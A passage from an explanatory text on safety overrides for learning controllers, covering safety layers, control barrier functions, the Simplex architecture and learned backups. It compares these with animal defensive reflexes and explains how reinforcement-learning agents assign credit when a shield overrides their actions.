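The numerator is the predicted overshoot. Suppose the signal is now 0, the limit is 2, the sensitivity is $(2,1)$ and the policy proposes $(1,1)$. The predicted signal is $2\times1+1\times1=3$, which is 1 too high. Since $g^\top g=5$, $\lambda$ is 0.2, and the corrected action is

$$(1,1)-0.2\times(2,1)=(0.6,\;0.8)$$

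The correction brings the signal to $2\times0.6+0.8=2$, exactly the limit. The first component falls by twice as much as the second because it has twice the effect on the signal. The correction moves the action by 0.45. Scaling both components down to two thirds of their original values would also satisfy the limit but would move the action by 0.47, and lowering only the first component would move it by 0.5.

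Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in simulation on a ball that has to follow a target inside a box and on a spaceship that has to reach a target without touching the walls. Over ten runs of each of four tasks, the agent never violated a constraint while it learned. Penalties for approaching the walls didn't prevent every violation. The results exclude the initial random episodes, some of which could end in a violation.

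### Control barrier functions

Control engineers often have equations of motion and can derive the constraint from them instead of learning it. Suppose the state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x)+B(x)u$, where $u$ is the action. The engineer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive in the region to be protected and negative outside it. In the definition that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives, $h$ is a *control barrier function* if, in every state,

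$$\sup_{u\in U}\; \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+B(x)u\big)\;\ge\;-\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

The left side is the greatest rate at which any available action can make $h$ rise. The function $\alpha$ is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. Engineers often use a constant times $h$ for $\alpha(h)$. The condition therefore requires that some action can keep $h$ from falling faster than $\alpha(h)$. This allows $h$ to fall quickly deep inside the region, but the limit tightens towards the edge, where $h$ may not fall at all.

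At each control step, a filter then looks for the action closest to the proposed one that respects the speed limit:

$$u^*=\arg\min_{u\in U}\lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+B(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha h(x)$$

A system that starts inside the region never leaves it, a property called *forward invariance*. The constraint is again linear in the action, so if the actuators have no limits, the safety layer's formula also solves this problem. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

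When a car drives towards a wall at a given speed, the correction grows as the distance shrinks. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) derives the barrier function for a vehicle that can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. At distance $d$ and speed $v$ it is $h=2d-v^2$, which is zero when the car can only just stop in time. If $u$ is the acceleration, $h$ changes at a rate of $-2v(1+u)$, so with a constant $\alpha$ the condition becomes $u\le \alpha h/(2v)-1$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a speed of 2 metres per second, the limits on $u$ are as follows.

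| Distance to the wall | $h$ | Highest acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 16 | 1 (no restriction) |
| 6 m | 8 | 0 (hold the speed) |
| 4 m | 4 | −0.5 (brake at half strength) |
| 2 m | 0 | −1 (brake fully) |

### Handing over to a trusted controller

Many machines have no known suitable $h$ but do have a simple controller that can bring them to safety. The *Simplex architecture*, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier, builds an override from such a controller. A complex controller, possibly a learned one, normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors it and, when necessary, switches to the *backup controller*, which is simple enough for engineers to verify. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777's main controller is highly optimised, and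 a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of the older design.

The switch has to happen while the backup controller can still recover the system. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the backup controller, starting from that state, keeps the system in recoverable states forever. In one version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the decision module predicts the state that the complex controller's next action would produce. If that state is recoverable, the action goes ahead. If it isn't, the backup takes over from the present state, which is recoverable because the module has applied the same test at every earlier step. The same reasoning shows that a shielded agent stays inside its winning region. The recoverable region can be smaller than the winning region, however,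 because it contains only the states that this particular backup can rescue.

The designer can compute the safe region in advance, or the module can simulate the backup controller from the predicted state until it reaches a condition known to be safe, such as standing still. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts its recovery path in flight. On the F-16 it has only one manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5g, and it starts this when the predicted path comes too close to the terrain. To set the timing, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they were no longer comfortable. The designers settled on a margin of 1.5 seconds. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered the aircraft less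 than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Requiring the backup to be verified in advance rules out many capable controllers, including neural networks. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this verification. In such designs, the backup only proposes a plan, and the system stores the last plan that passed the check. If the backup later fails to find a new one, the system follows the stored plan. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

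The three designs differ in how much they leave to learning and in what they guarantee.

| | Fixed in advance | Learned | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear safety layer | Limit and projection formula | Sensitivities and the policy | The predicted signal is within the limit at the next step | Accurate linear model; at most one active constraint; a safe action exists |
| Control barrier function | $h$, $\alpha$ and the equations of motion | Only the policy, if anything | The state never leaves the protected region | Correct equations; a start inside the region; some available action always meets the condition |
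| Simplex architecture | Backup controller and switching rule | Only the complex controller, if anything | The system never enters a forbidden state | A recoverable start; a correct model, backup and decision module |

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects the machine only from faults in the complex controller. If a software fault stops the decision module itself, the guarantee no longer holds.

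### How the correction can fail

If the model is wrong, the boundary is in the wrong place. If the true sensitivity in the numerical example is $(2.5,1)$ rather than $(2,1)$, the "corrected" action $(0.6,0.8)$ raises the signal to 2.3. The linear model also lacks a term for changes that happen without any action, so it predicts that a spaceship with its engines off will stay where it is, although the ship may be drifting towards a wall. Barrier functions tolerate some error of this kind. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a somewhat larger region than the intended one. A designer can also tighten the limit by the largest error expected, but this blocks more safe actions.

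Real machines have several limits at once, and enforcing one can break another. Suppose we add a second rule to the example, so that the second component may exceed the first by at most 0.1. The proposal $(1,1)$ satisfies this rule, but the correction to $(0.6,0.8)$ violates it. The nearest action that satisfies both rules is about $(0.63,0.73)$, where their boundaries cross. Dalal and colleagues assume that only one constraint is active at a time. They defend this for navigation, where one obstacle is usually the closest, and suggest merging several distances into one signal by taking the smallest.

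*Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) replaces the assumption with a test. Its filter moves the proposed action onto the boundaries of all the constraints it violates, then checks whether the result breaks a constraint that the proposal satisfied and whether a smaller correction would have been enough. If the result passes both checks, it is provably the nearest safe action. If it fails, the filter can try each combination of constraints that might be active together. This is manageable with two action components and ten constraints, which give at most 56 combinations, but seven components and twenty constraints give up to about 138,000, so a standard optimisation solver is the better choice there.

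All of this assumes that a safe action exists. If neither component in the example can go below 0.9, the signal will reach at least 2.7, and the projection has no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) address this conflict between safety constraints and actuator limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For linear systems, they provide tests that a designer can run beforehand to check whether the filter will always have a solution within a given region. Dalal and colleagues more simply assume that the real system has a conservative emergency routine, which takes over at the limit and runs until the system is well away from it. Their safety layer reduces how often this backup routine has to act.

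An action can also satisfy the constraint at the next step and still make a later violation unavoidable, as when a car nears a cliff too fast to stop. The linear safety layer checks only the next step, so Dalal and colleagues set its limit some distance before the real one. A fixed margin is enough only up to a certain speed. For the car in the table, 10 centimetres is enough up to about 0.45 metres per second, but at 2 metres per second the car needs 2 metres to stop.

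A barrier function solves this by including speed in $h$, so that the margin grows as the car goes faster. As with the tank's winning region, the protected region is then smaller than the set of allowed states, and *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) notes that this is generally unavoidable. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the methods for finding such regions don't generally scale to complex systems and may produce regions much smaller than necessary. When a region is that small, the filter stops many actions that would have been safe.

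### Learning the certificate or the backup

Recent work tries to learn the parts that engineers find hard to supply. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) trains a neural network to provide the constraint for a robot arm. The network represents a *Lyapunov function* $V$, which measures how far the arm is from the desired motion and must shrink at a set rate. A learned policy adds torques to those of a classical controller, and a filter projects the result onto the torques that make $V$ shrink fast enough. The filter uses the same projection formula as Dalal and colleagues, with $V$ in place of the safety signal.

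This reduced the tracking error by 41 per cent compared with the classical controller alone on a simulated two-joint arm carrying 0.4 kilograms, the centre of the load range in training. But with loads of 0.8 kilograms or more, the error was 23 to 39 per cent higher than the classical controller's, and with no load and normal friction it was 22 radians, compared with 0.5 for the classical controller. With a hand-derived $V$, the reduction at 0.4 kilograms was only 5 per cent, no better than without a filter.

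Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute the worst result to the formula's denominator, which is close to zero where torque has almost no effect on $V$. If the sensitivity in the earlier example were $(0.02,0.01)$, removing an overshoot of only 0.1 would require a correction of $(4,2)$, several times the size of the proposed action. Where the sensitivity is exactly zero, a solution exists only if $V$ is already shrinking fast enough by itself. Their stability proof covers a bounded operating region and requires a margin for model error. When they added a margin in the test at 0.4 kilograms, the arm did worse than the classical controller. The proof therefore does not cover the best-performing version when the model is wrong.

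Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, learn the backup instead. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data. A second policy explores, and the cautious one takes over when the exploring policy could exhaust a budget for harm. The exploring policy may take action $a_t$ as long as

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau\;+\;\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)\;<\;d$$

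where $d$ is the budget, the sum is the cost so far, and $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes $a_t$ and then follows the cautious policy. The estimate includes a surcharge wherever the learned model of the environment is uncertain. Ignoring the discount factor, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 6. An action with an estimate of 3.5 may go ahead, while one with an estimate of 4.5 triggers the handover. As the agent collects data, the surcharge shrinks and the cautious policy has to intervene less often.

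Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode respects the budget. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, a cautious policy that is safe under every model compatible with the initial knowledge, and error bars that contain the true values. In practice the error bars come from disagreement among several neural networks and aren't guaranteed to contain the true values. The budget limits expected cost, so individual accidents can still happen. In experiments, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning on five simulated tasks and on a small real race car that learned to drive around three tyres. By the end of training, the car's reward was about twice that of the cautious policy. The car experiment had five runs, too few to say much about rare failures.

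### Nudging and replacing

The safety layer and the barrier filter *nudge* the proposed action, changing it only as much as the constraint requires. In the numerical example, the correction runs entirely along the direction $(2,1)$ and leaves the perpendicular part of the action unchanged. The Simplex architecture *replaces* the proposed action, so after the switch the executed action no longer depends on it. SOOPER also replaces the proposed action, but its substitute comes from a learned policy that responds to the state.

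Nudging preserves more of the policy's proposed action, but it requires knowing how every possible action affects safety. It can also leave the agent stuck. If a robot's goal lies directly behind an obstacle, its policy keeps directing it straight ahead, and the nearest safe command may be to stand still. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points, along with cases in which the filter makes the system circle forever or move away without limit.

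Replacing the action requires much less knowledge, because the designer only has to establish when one response works. However, the change is abrupt, and the designer needs a rule for handing control back. If the complex controller resumes as soon as the danger has passed, it may steer straight back into danger, and the two controllers alternate rapidly. Hobbs and colleagues call this *chatter* and warn that it can wear out actuators. A *latched* override avoids chatter by holding the response until a separate release condition is met. The F-16's system, for example, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. Hobbs and colleagues expect barrier filters to be smooth, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering among the drawbacks of safety filters and favours Simplex for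 machines with little computing power.

Defensive reflexes mostly replace the intended action instead of changing it to the nearest harmless one. The cook's arm pulls back regardless of where she meant to move it, much as the F-16 levels its wings and climbs whatever the pilot intended. A Pavlovian bias is closer to a small adjustment, because learning still influences the choice.

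## How defensive reflexes work in animals

A crayfish starts its escape about 4 milliseconds after a sharp tap on the tail, while a mouse takes nearly half a second to start running from a shadow overhead. Neither animal needs training to respond, but the mouse uses the extra time to gauge the threat, and it runs to a shelter whose position it has learned. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* (Evans, Stempel and colleagues, 2019) describes a range of escape responses, from reflex-like movements such as the crayfish's to escapes that depend on memory and on choosing between options.

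### Pulling a limb away from pain

Heat or pressure that could damage tissue excites *nociceptors*, sensory neurons with endings in the skin. According to *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior*, heat signals travel to the spinal cord in thin Aδ fibres and in C fibres, which are thinner and slower. In the cord, a local network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons processes the signals, and other neurons relay them to the brain. The network also activates motor neurons for muscles at several joints, so the whole limb pulls back.

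Researchers can time this reflex with electric shocks, which start at an exact moment. In *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses*, Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings from 40 women, half of whom had fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. The women received shocks to the sole of the foot while electrodes recorded activity in the shin muscle that lifts the foot. In the 382 painful reflexes analysed, the muscle became active after 96 milliseconds on average in both groups. The foot moves slightly later.

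About half of these reflexes began between 50 and 90 milliseconds after the shock. Researchers usually discard such early responses because they attribute them to touch fibres, which are thicker than Aδ fibres and conduct faster. Thorell and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 49 metres per second for early responses and 18.5 for late ones, or 20 and 54 milliseconds per metre of nerve. But the early reflexes came with just as much pain as the late ones. Human skin also contains nociceptors that conduct as fast as touch fibres, although nobody has yet shown that they cause the early reflexes. A painful reflex required a stronger shock than pain alone, so pain does not always make the limb withdraw.

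Infants have the flexion reflex very early in life, without having to learn it. Cornelissen, Fabrizi and colleagues (2013), in *Postnatal Temporal, Spatial and Modality Tuning of Nociceptive Cutaneous Flexion Reflexes*, recorded activity in a thigh muscle in infants less than two weeks old, some of them premature, while staff pricked their heels for medical reasons. All the infants showed a reflex lasting more than four seconds. The response was weaker in infants born after longer pregnancies, so development continues to tune the reflex.

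The withdrawal reflex gains speed by taking little account of circumstances. It does adjust to the location of the stimulus, and *Spinal spatial integration of nociception and its functional role* reports that the muscles involved depend on which part of the foot is in danger. But *The nociceptive withdrawal reflex does not adapt to joint position change*, a study of the arm's response to painful shocks to a finger, found that neither the position of the joints nor a short period of practice altered the reflex. The same pattern of muscle activity can move the hand in different directions depending on how the arm is bent, so the reflex may not always move the hand in the best direction to escape.

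### The crayfish's tail-flip

A crayfish has two pairs of giant neurons that run along its nerve cord. The *medial giants* receive signals from the head, and the *lateral giants* receive them from the tail and abdomen. *The giant escape neurons of crayfish* (Herberholz, 2022) reviews a century of research on these cells, including a nearly complete map of the lateral giants' circuit.

The circuit starts with fine hairs on the tail, which bend when something touches them or disturbs the water. Sensory neurons carry the signal to a lateral giant neuron, partly through *electrical synapses*, where current flows directly from one cell into the next. In adults, this electrical input is too weak on its own, and the lateral giant fires on chemical input that arrives slightly later. It responds best when many signals arrive at once, so a sharp tap triggers it more easily than a gradual push. A single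 impulse from the lateral giant is enough to excite the large motor neurons that make the abdomen fold like a jack-knife.

The axons of the medial giants are about 0.2 millimetres thick in adults and carry impulses at 15 to 20 metres per second. Impulses travel faster in the fast fibres of a human leg, but the crayfish's signal travels only a few centimetres.

The giant neurons give the crayfish little choice of direction. A tap on the abdomen sends it up and forwards, and a tap on the head sends it backwards. The wiring fixes both the kind of stimulus that triggers the escape and the movement that follows. Juvenile crayfish already use these circuits against predators. Crayfish can also flip without the giant neurons, at varying angles and directions, but after a tap from an experimenter this takes about 200 milliseconds instead of 4. *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator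 Avoidance* notes that biologists have traditionally seen the giant-neuron escape as trading flexibility for speed.

In one experiment that Herberholz describes, dragonfly nymphs attacked juvenile crayfish while electrodes in the water recorded which circuit responded. The crayfish escaped in 44 to 50 per cent of attacks when a giant neuron fired, and in 20 per cent when they flipped their tails using a slower circuit instead. The difference may not be due to the circuits alone, because the giant neurons responded to attacks on the front or rear and the slower circuit responded to attacks on the middle of the body.

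The giant neurons' speed advantage was also much smaller than in the tapping experiments, since flips without them took only about twice as long. Herberholz suggests that crayfish watch an approaching predator and prepare the slower circuit in advance. Crayfish caught in a nymph's jaws often used that circuit to make several more flips, which raised the overall escape rate to about 80 per cent.

### The fruit fly's two take-offs

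When an object approaches a fruit fly, its image on the fly's eye expands, or *looms*. The fly can take off in two ways. In the long take-off, it raises its wings, then pushes off with its middle legs while bringing the wings down. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* describes the short take-off, in which the fly extends its legs with its wings tucked against its body. The short version takes less than 7 milliseconds from the first movement until the feet leave the ground, but the fly is less stable in the air.

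A pair of neurons called the *giant fibres* triggers the short take-off. They run from the brain to the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where they connect electrically to the motor neurons of the jump muscles. *Shorter-duration escapes driven by Drosophila giant interneurons promote survival during predation* (Chai, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) cites a travel time of 0.29 milliseconds along the giant fibre. One impulse is enough to trigger the take-off, and the jump muscle responds in less than a millisecond.

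Other, thinner neurons produce the long take-off. In the model that Chai and colleagues favour, these neurons respond to weaker looming and so usually fire first, but their signal takes longer to reach the muscles. If the giant fibre fires soon enough, its signal reaches the muscles first and the fly makes a short take-off. Recordings support this role for timing. The giant fibre can fire during both kinds of take-off, but according to *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, it fires earlier in the short ones.

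The giant fibre receives input from two types of visual neuron, LPLC2 cells, which signal the size of the image, and LC4 cells, which signal how fast it expands. It fires when a rapidly expanding image reaches about 40 degrees. How much warning this gives follows from geometry. An object of half-width $r$ at distance $d$ covers an angle $\theta$ with $\tan(\theta/2)=r/d$. If it approaches at a constant speed $v$, the time left before contact is

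$$t=\frac{r/v}{\tan(\theta/2)}\approx 2.7\,\frac{r}{v}\qquad\text{for }\theta=40^\circ$$

Chai and colleagues used artificial stimuli with $r/v$ equal to 40 or 10 milliseconds, which leave 110 or 27 milliseconds between the stimulus reaching 40 degrees and the simulated collision. They also filmed attacks by damselflies, which prey on fruit flies. A damselfly's head spans 40 degrees of the fly's view at a distance of about 3 millimetres. At 0.167 metres per second, the average peak speed in the films, the damselfly covers this distance in 18 milliseconds, and its legs can reach the fly sooner.

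A reflex triggered at a fixed angle thus gives less warning of a faster attacker, much as a fixed safety margin is too small for a car that approaches a cliff too fast. Input from the LC4 cells may partly compensate for this.

To find out what the giant fibres contribute, Chai and colleagues genetically silenced them. In tests with artificial looming, fewer of the silenced flies took off, and those that did almost never made a short take-off. They started their take-offs no later than normal flies, but finished later when the stimulus was fast. In 31 trials, 100 silenced and 100 normal flies shared a chamber with ten damselflies for eight hours, and the damselflies ate more of the silenced flies. Films of individual attacks suggest that silencing halved the chance of escape, but they show only 31 attacks, and the two kinds of fly were filmed on different days, so the mixed-group trials are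 better evidence.

These results give the giant fibre a different role from the crayfish's giant neurons. Its speed matters because its signal has to overtake those of the fly's slower neurons, but it doesn't make the fly react sooner. The fly doesn't need to learn this from predators, since laboratory strains bred without them for several generations still have both pathways.

### The mouse's run for shelter

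A dark disc that expands overhead makes a mouse run for shelter, as if a bird of prey were diving at it. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice escaped from the overhead disc in 42 of 56 trials, and half of these escapes began within 0.45 seconds. When the disc appeared to the side, they escaped in 36 of 68 trials, with a median delay of 1.79 seconds, and many slowed down before they ran. *The neural circuits of innate fear* mentions defensive responses to looming that begin after as little as 0.25 seconds.

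The signal passes from the eye to the superior colliculus, a region of the midbrain that detects threats, and then to the periaqueductal grey, which starts the escape. Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2018), in *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions*, recorded and manipulated excitatory neurons in both regions. Activity in the colliculus varied with the strength of the threat, while activity in the upper part of the periaqueductal grey varied with whether the mouse chose to escape and how vigorously it ran.

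The connection from the colliculus to the periaqueductal grey is weak and unreliable, although the mouse can't escape without it. Evans and colleagues propose that this weakness sets the threshold for escape. A few impulses from the colliculus usually have no effect. During a serious threat, neurons in the colliculus excite one another and keep firing, and the rapid firing temporarily strengthens the connection. Together these effects can activate the periaqueductal grey. The connection therefore filters out weak or brief signals, so the mouse doesn't flee from every passing shadow.

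The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Primed to fire* (2026), which reports on a newer preprint from the same laboratory, describes what happens after the filter. The researchers recorded electrical activity inside neurons of the periaqueductal grey while mice ran to shelter on a platform floating on air. The neurons were silent while the mice explored but needed very little input to fire. Some fired at a threat even when the mouse stayed put. Whether it ran depended on how many neurons fired, and nobody yet knows how many it takes. The neurons responded in the same way to threatening sounds and sights, so the command to escape no longer contains information about the kind of threat.

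Mice don't have to learn that looming is dangerous, but they aren't born able to escape. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, 11 of 12 mice aged 16 days did not run from a looming disc. Their eyes had been open for only a few days and they still moved slowly, so immature vision or movement may be the reason. Learning also contributes to the escape. According to the 2019 review by Evans and colleagues, animals run to the refuge they know, change course if it has moved, and tend to freeze if they know of no refuge within reach. In *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018) found separate pathways from the colliculus for running and freezing.

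The mouse gives up less for speed than the crayfish or the fly. It keeps control over its route and running speed, though its escape command leaves out details about the threat and it may lose a meal by running. It also starts its escape much later, and a crayfish already in contact with a predator could not safely wait that long.

### Learned danger signals and the Pavlovian bias

In all four cases the animal reacts to a signal that it did not have to learn. But animals also have innate reactions to signals whose meaning they have learned. If an experimenter repeatedly plays a tone just before shocking a rat's feet, the rat soon freezes when it hears the tone. Through this process, called *Pavlovian conditioning*, the rat learns that the tone predicts a shock, but it doesn't have to learn how to freeze.

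| Behaviour | Danger signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A person pulls a hand away from heat | Innate | Innate |
| A mouse runs from a looming shadow | Innate | Innate tendency to run, learned destination |
| A rat freezes at a tone that has preceded shocks | Learned | Innate |
| A rat presses a lever that prevents shocks | Learned | Learned |

In a true reflex, such as withdrawal from heat, the stimulus triggers a set movement through a short pathway, without the animal having to expect anything. When a rat freezes at a tone it has learned predicts a shock, the freezing depends on expecting the shock, so it weakens if the tone stops predicting one. The shock itself more often makes a rat jump or run than freeze.

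Learned signals let an animal use existing defences against new dangers without getting hurt first. The 2019 review describes fish that learn to recognise a new predator when its scent or appearance coincides with a chemical from injured fish of their own species. Ants form a general memory of their predators' pit traps after a single escape. Freezing gives an animal time to gather information about a threat.

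This kind of expectation can influence choices in which freezing or withdrawing brings no benefit, and the *Pavlovian bias* is that influence. A common model of choice, which Mahajan and Seymour include in their review, gives actions with higher learned values a higher probability. A simple way to represent the bias is to add an amount $b$ to the value of the innate response:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{(Q(a)+b(a))/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{(Q(a')+b(a'))/\tau}}$$

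The number $\tau$ sets how random the choices are, and $b(a)$ is zero for all other actions. Suppose $\tau$ is 1 and an animal has learned that approaching some food is worth 2 and withdrawing is worth 0. Without a bias, it withdraws 12 per cent of the time. It withdraws 27 per cent of the time with a bias of 1, and 73 per cent with a bias of 3. If the food then becomes worth 5 and the bias stays at 3, the animal withdraws only 12 per cent of the time, because a large enough reward can outweigh the bias.

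This formula adjusts the policy's probabilities in the same way as a probabilistic logic shield, except that a finite bias can't rule an action out completely. A Pavlovian bias is therefore a weaker override than a reflex or an ordinary shield.

This bias also differs from a learned penalty, which enough later reward can cancel out. Mahajan and Seymour discuss models with a separate system for learning about punishment, in which rewards can't overwrite the memory of harm. The animal in the example may still go for the food, but it remains afraid. Such a bias need not come from conditioning. Mahajan and Seymour interpret the fear of new objects as a pessimistic starting value, which makes an animal cautious before it has learned anything about them.

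### Comparing reflexes and shields part by part

The four circuits make it possible to fill in the comparison between reflexes and shields in more detail.

| Part | Defensive reflex | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A cue such as heat, touch or looming | A proposed action that is not on the safe list |
| Look-ahead | None, or a rough forecast built into the threshold | All futures that the model allows, or a limited number of steps |
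| Boundary | A threshold for firing | The edge of the region from which the rule can still be kept |
| Substitute action | One or a few set movements; more choice in slower circuits | Any safe action, or a fixed one |
| Rule for who is in control | The signal that arrives first or crosses the threshold | The shield, whenever the proposal is unsafe |
| Speed | Often faster than the alternative behaviour | Usually the policy's own pace |
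| Grounds for trusting it | It helped ancestors survive often enough | A proof that holds if the model is correct |
| Adjustment | Changes with age, bodily state and experience | Usually none until someone recomputes it |

The withdrawal reflex and the crayfish's giant neurons differ most clearly from a shield in look-ahead, because they respond when the danger has already reached the body. The fly's threshold does contain a forecast of the predator's approach, since an object that looks large and keeps expanding will probably arrive within milliseconds. The forecast doesn't cover what would happen if the fly stayed where it was and cleaned its wings instead of jumping. The mouse comes closer to a shield because its response depends on whether it can reach a shelter, though its midbrain circuit doesn't check every action it might take.

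Speed is an advantage of some defensive reflexes, but not all. It matters most for the crayfish, though the giant neurons' fiftyfold lead shrank to about twofold in real attacks. Human withdrawal starts sooner than most voluntary movements. The fly's giant fibre, however, helps it finish its take-off sooner but not start sooner, and the mouse takes several hundred milliseconds to decide. Some engineered overrides need speed too, such as Bresa's check on a moving robot.

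The number of available responses depends on the circuit in animals and on the design in machines. A giant neuron in the crayfish triggers only one movement, and the F-16's ground-avoidance system is also limited to one. The crayfish's slower circuit can vary the angle of the movement, and the mouse can choose a route. A pre-action shield allows more choice than any of these, but a post-action shield with a fixed substitute allows only one response.

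A shield's proof covers every event that its model allows, however rare, but no reflex has that kind of guarantee. The crayfish's fast flips failed in at least half of the recorded attacks, though natural selection could still have favoured them because the slower flips failed in four out of five. Chai and colleagues show that the giant fibre helps flies survive damselflies today, but note that fruit flies live in many places without damselflies, so the response is probably adapted to a range of predators and may not be the best one against any of them.

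Defensive reflexes and shields differ less in how adjustable they are. Hunger, habituation and context can all suppress escape responses, and a shield with a risk budget becomes stricter or looser as the agent uses that budget.

All four animal systems and the shield have a response ready before danger arises and a boundary at which it takes priority over what the animal or agent was doing. They differ in how the boundary is found and in whether the response is guaranteed to work. In both respects, a reflex is closer to a simple backup controller with a fixed trigger than to a shield computed from a rule.

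## What a policy learns while it is being overridden

When the tank's agent proposes "open" at 94 litres, the shield keeps the valve shut, so the reward that follows reflects a shut valve. The agent must credit this reward to either the action it proposed or the one the shield executed. The choice doesn't affect safety while the shield is running, but it does affect what the agent proposes next time, and therefore how often the shield has to intervene and what would happen without it.

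### Which action gets the credit

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four ways for an agent to learn from a step in which its action was overridden. The agent can assign the reward to the executed action, to the action it proposed, or to the proposed action after subtracting a penalty for triggering the override. It can also make two updates from the same step, one for the executed action and one for the penalised proposal.

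The tank example shows what the agent learns under each scheme. Suppose all rewards are energy costs, the best return the agent can get from 94 litres is −20, every estimate starts at 0, and the penalty for a blocked proposal is 5. After long training, the estimates at 94 litres are as follows.

| What the agent credits | Estimate for "open" | Estimate for "close" | What it prefers to propose |
|---|---|---|---|
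| Executed action | 0 (never updated) | −20 | "Open" |
| Proposal | −20 | −20 | Neither |
| Proposal, with a penalty | −25 | −20 | "Close" |
| Executed action and penalised proposal | −25 | −20 | "Close" |

An agent that updates its estimates only for actions that were executed leaves "open" at 0. Because 0 is higher than −20, the agent proposes "open" on every visit, and the shield blocks it every time. The error can also spread, because Q-learning updates each state using the highest estimate in the next one, so the untested 0 inflates the estimates of all the states that lead to 94 litres. An agent that knows which actions are safe can prevent this by taking the maximum over those actions alone, as Krasowski and colleagues prescribe for agents that choose from a list of safe actions.

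If the agent credits its proposals, both estimates settle at −20. They are accurate while the shield is running, because the valve stays shut whichever action the agent proposes, but they give the agent no reason to prefer "close".

A penalty for blocked proposals gives the agent a reason to stop making them. Unlike with a learned penalty for harm, the agent can learn from this one without ever flooding the floor. It also has little to gain by accepting the penalty, since it can usually get the same result without it by proposing the substitute action itself.

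### What the benchmark found

Krasowski and colleagues compared these schemes on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a quadrotor at a fixed point in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. For each task, they computed one safe region and used it for every override. One override replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, another projected them onto the nearest safe action, and a third let the agent choose only among safe actions.

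No agent with an override violated the safety rule, during training or afterwards. Random replacement earned more reward on average than the other two types. Of the four schemes, crediting the proposal with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, although the penalty was a constant. On the quadrotor task, the penalised agents earned more on average than agents without any override.

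The best scheme also depends on the learning algorithm. The next table gives the percentage of steps at which the random-replacement override still intervened after training on the quadrotor task.

| What the agent credits | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 23 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| Proposal, with a penalty | 10 | 0 | 13 | 5 |
| Executed action | 86 | 82 | 7 | 5 |
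| Executed action and penalised proposal | 41 | 32 | 6 | 5 |

PPO did very badly when it learned from executed actions, but TD3 and SAC did not. PPO is *on-policy*, so it assumes its current policy chose the actions it learns from. TD3 and SAC are *off-policy* and can learn from actions that came from elsewhere.

This happens because PPO, roughly speaking, raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turn out worse. If the expectation is a little too high, every action seems slightly worse than expected. When the policy itself chooses the actions, these errors cancel out on average and do no harm. But suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action 95 per cent of the time and the override always executes the same substitute. Then only the substitute ever seems worse than expected. PPO lowers the substitute's probability, so the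 policy proposes the dangerous action even more often.

Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty where possible, and learning from executed actions only with off-policy algorithms. But their two tasks favour the penalty, because in both the reward is highest at a resting point well inside the safe region. A penalty that pushes proposals away from the boundary also pushes them towards the reward. The paper warns that other tasks may need more careful tuning and that the penalty could fail altogether.

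### Why learning can still converge

If the override counts as part of the environment, an agent that records each reward under the action it proposed is keeping correct records, even when that action was never carried out. Proposing "open" at 94 litres is then an action that leaves the valve shut.

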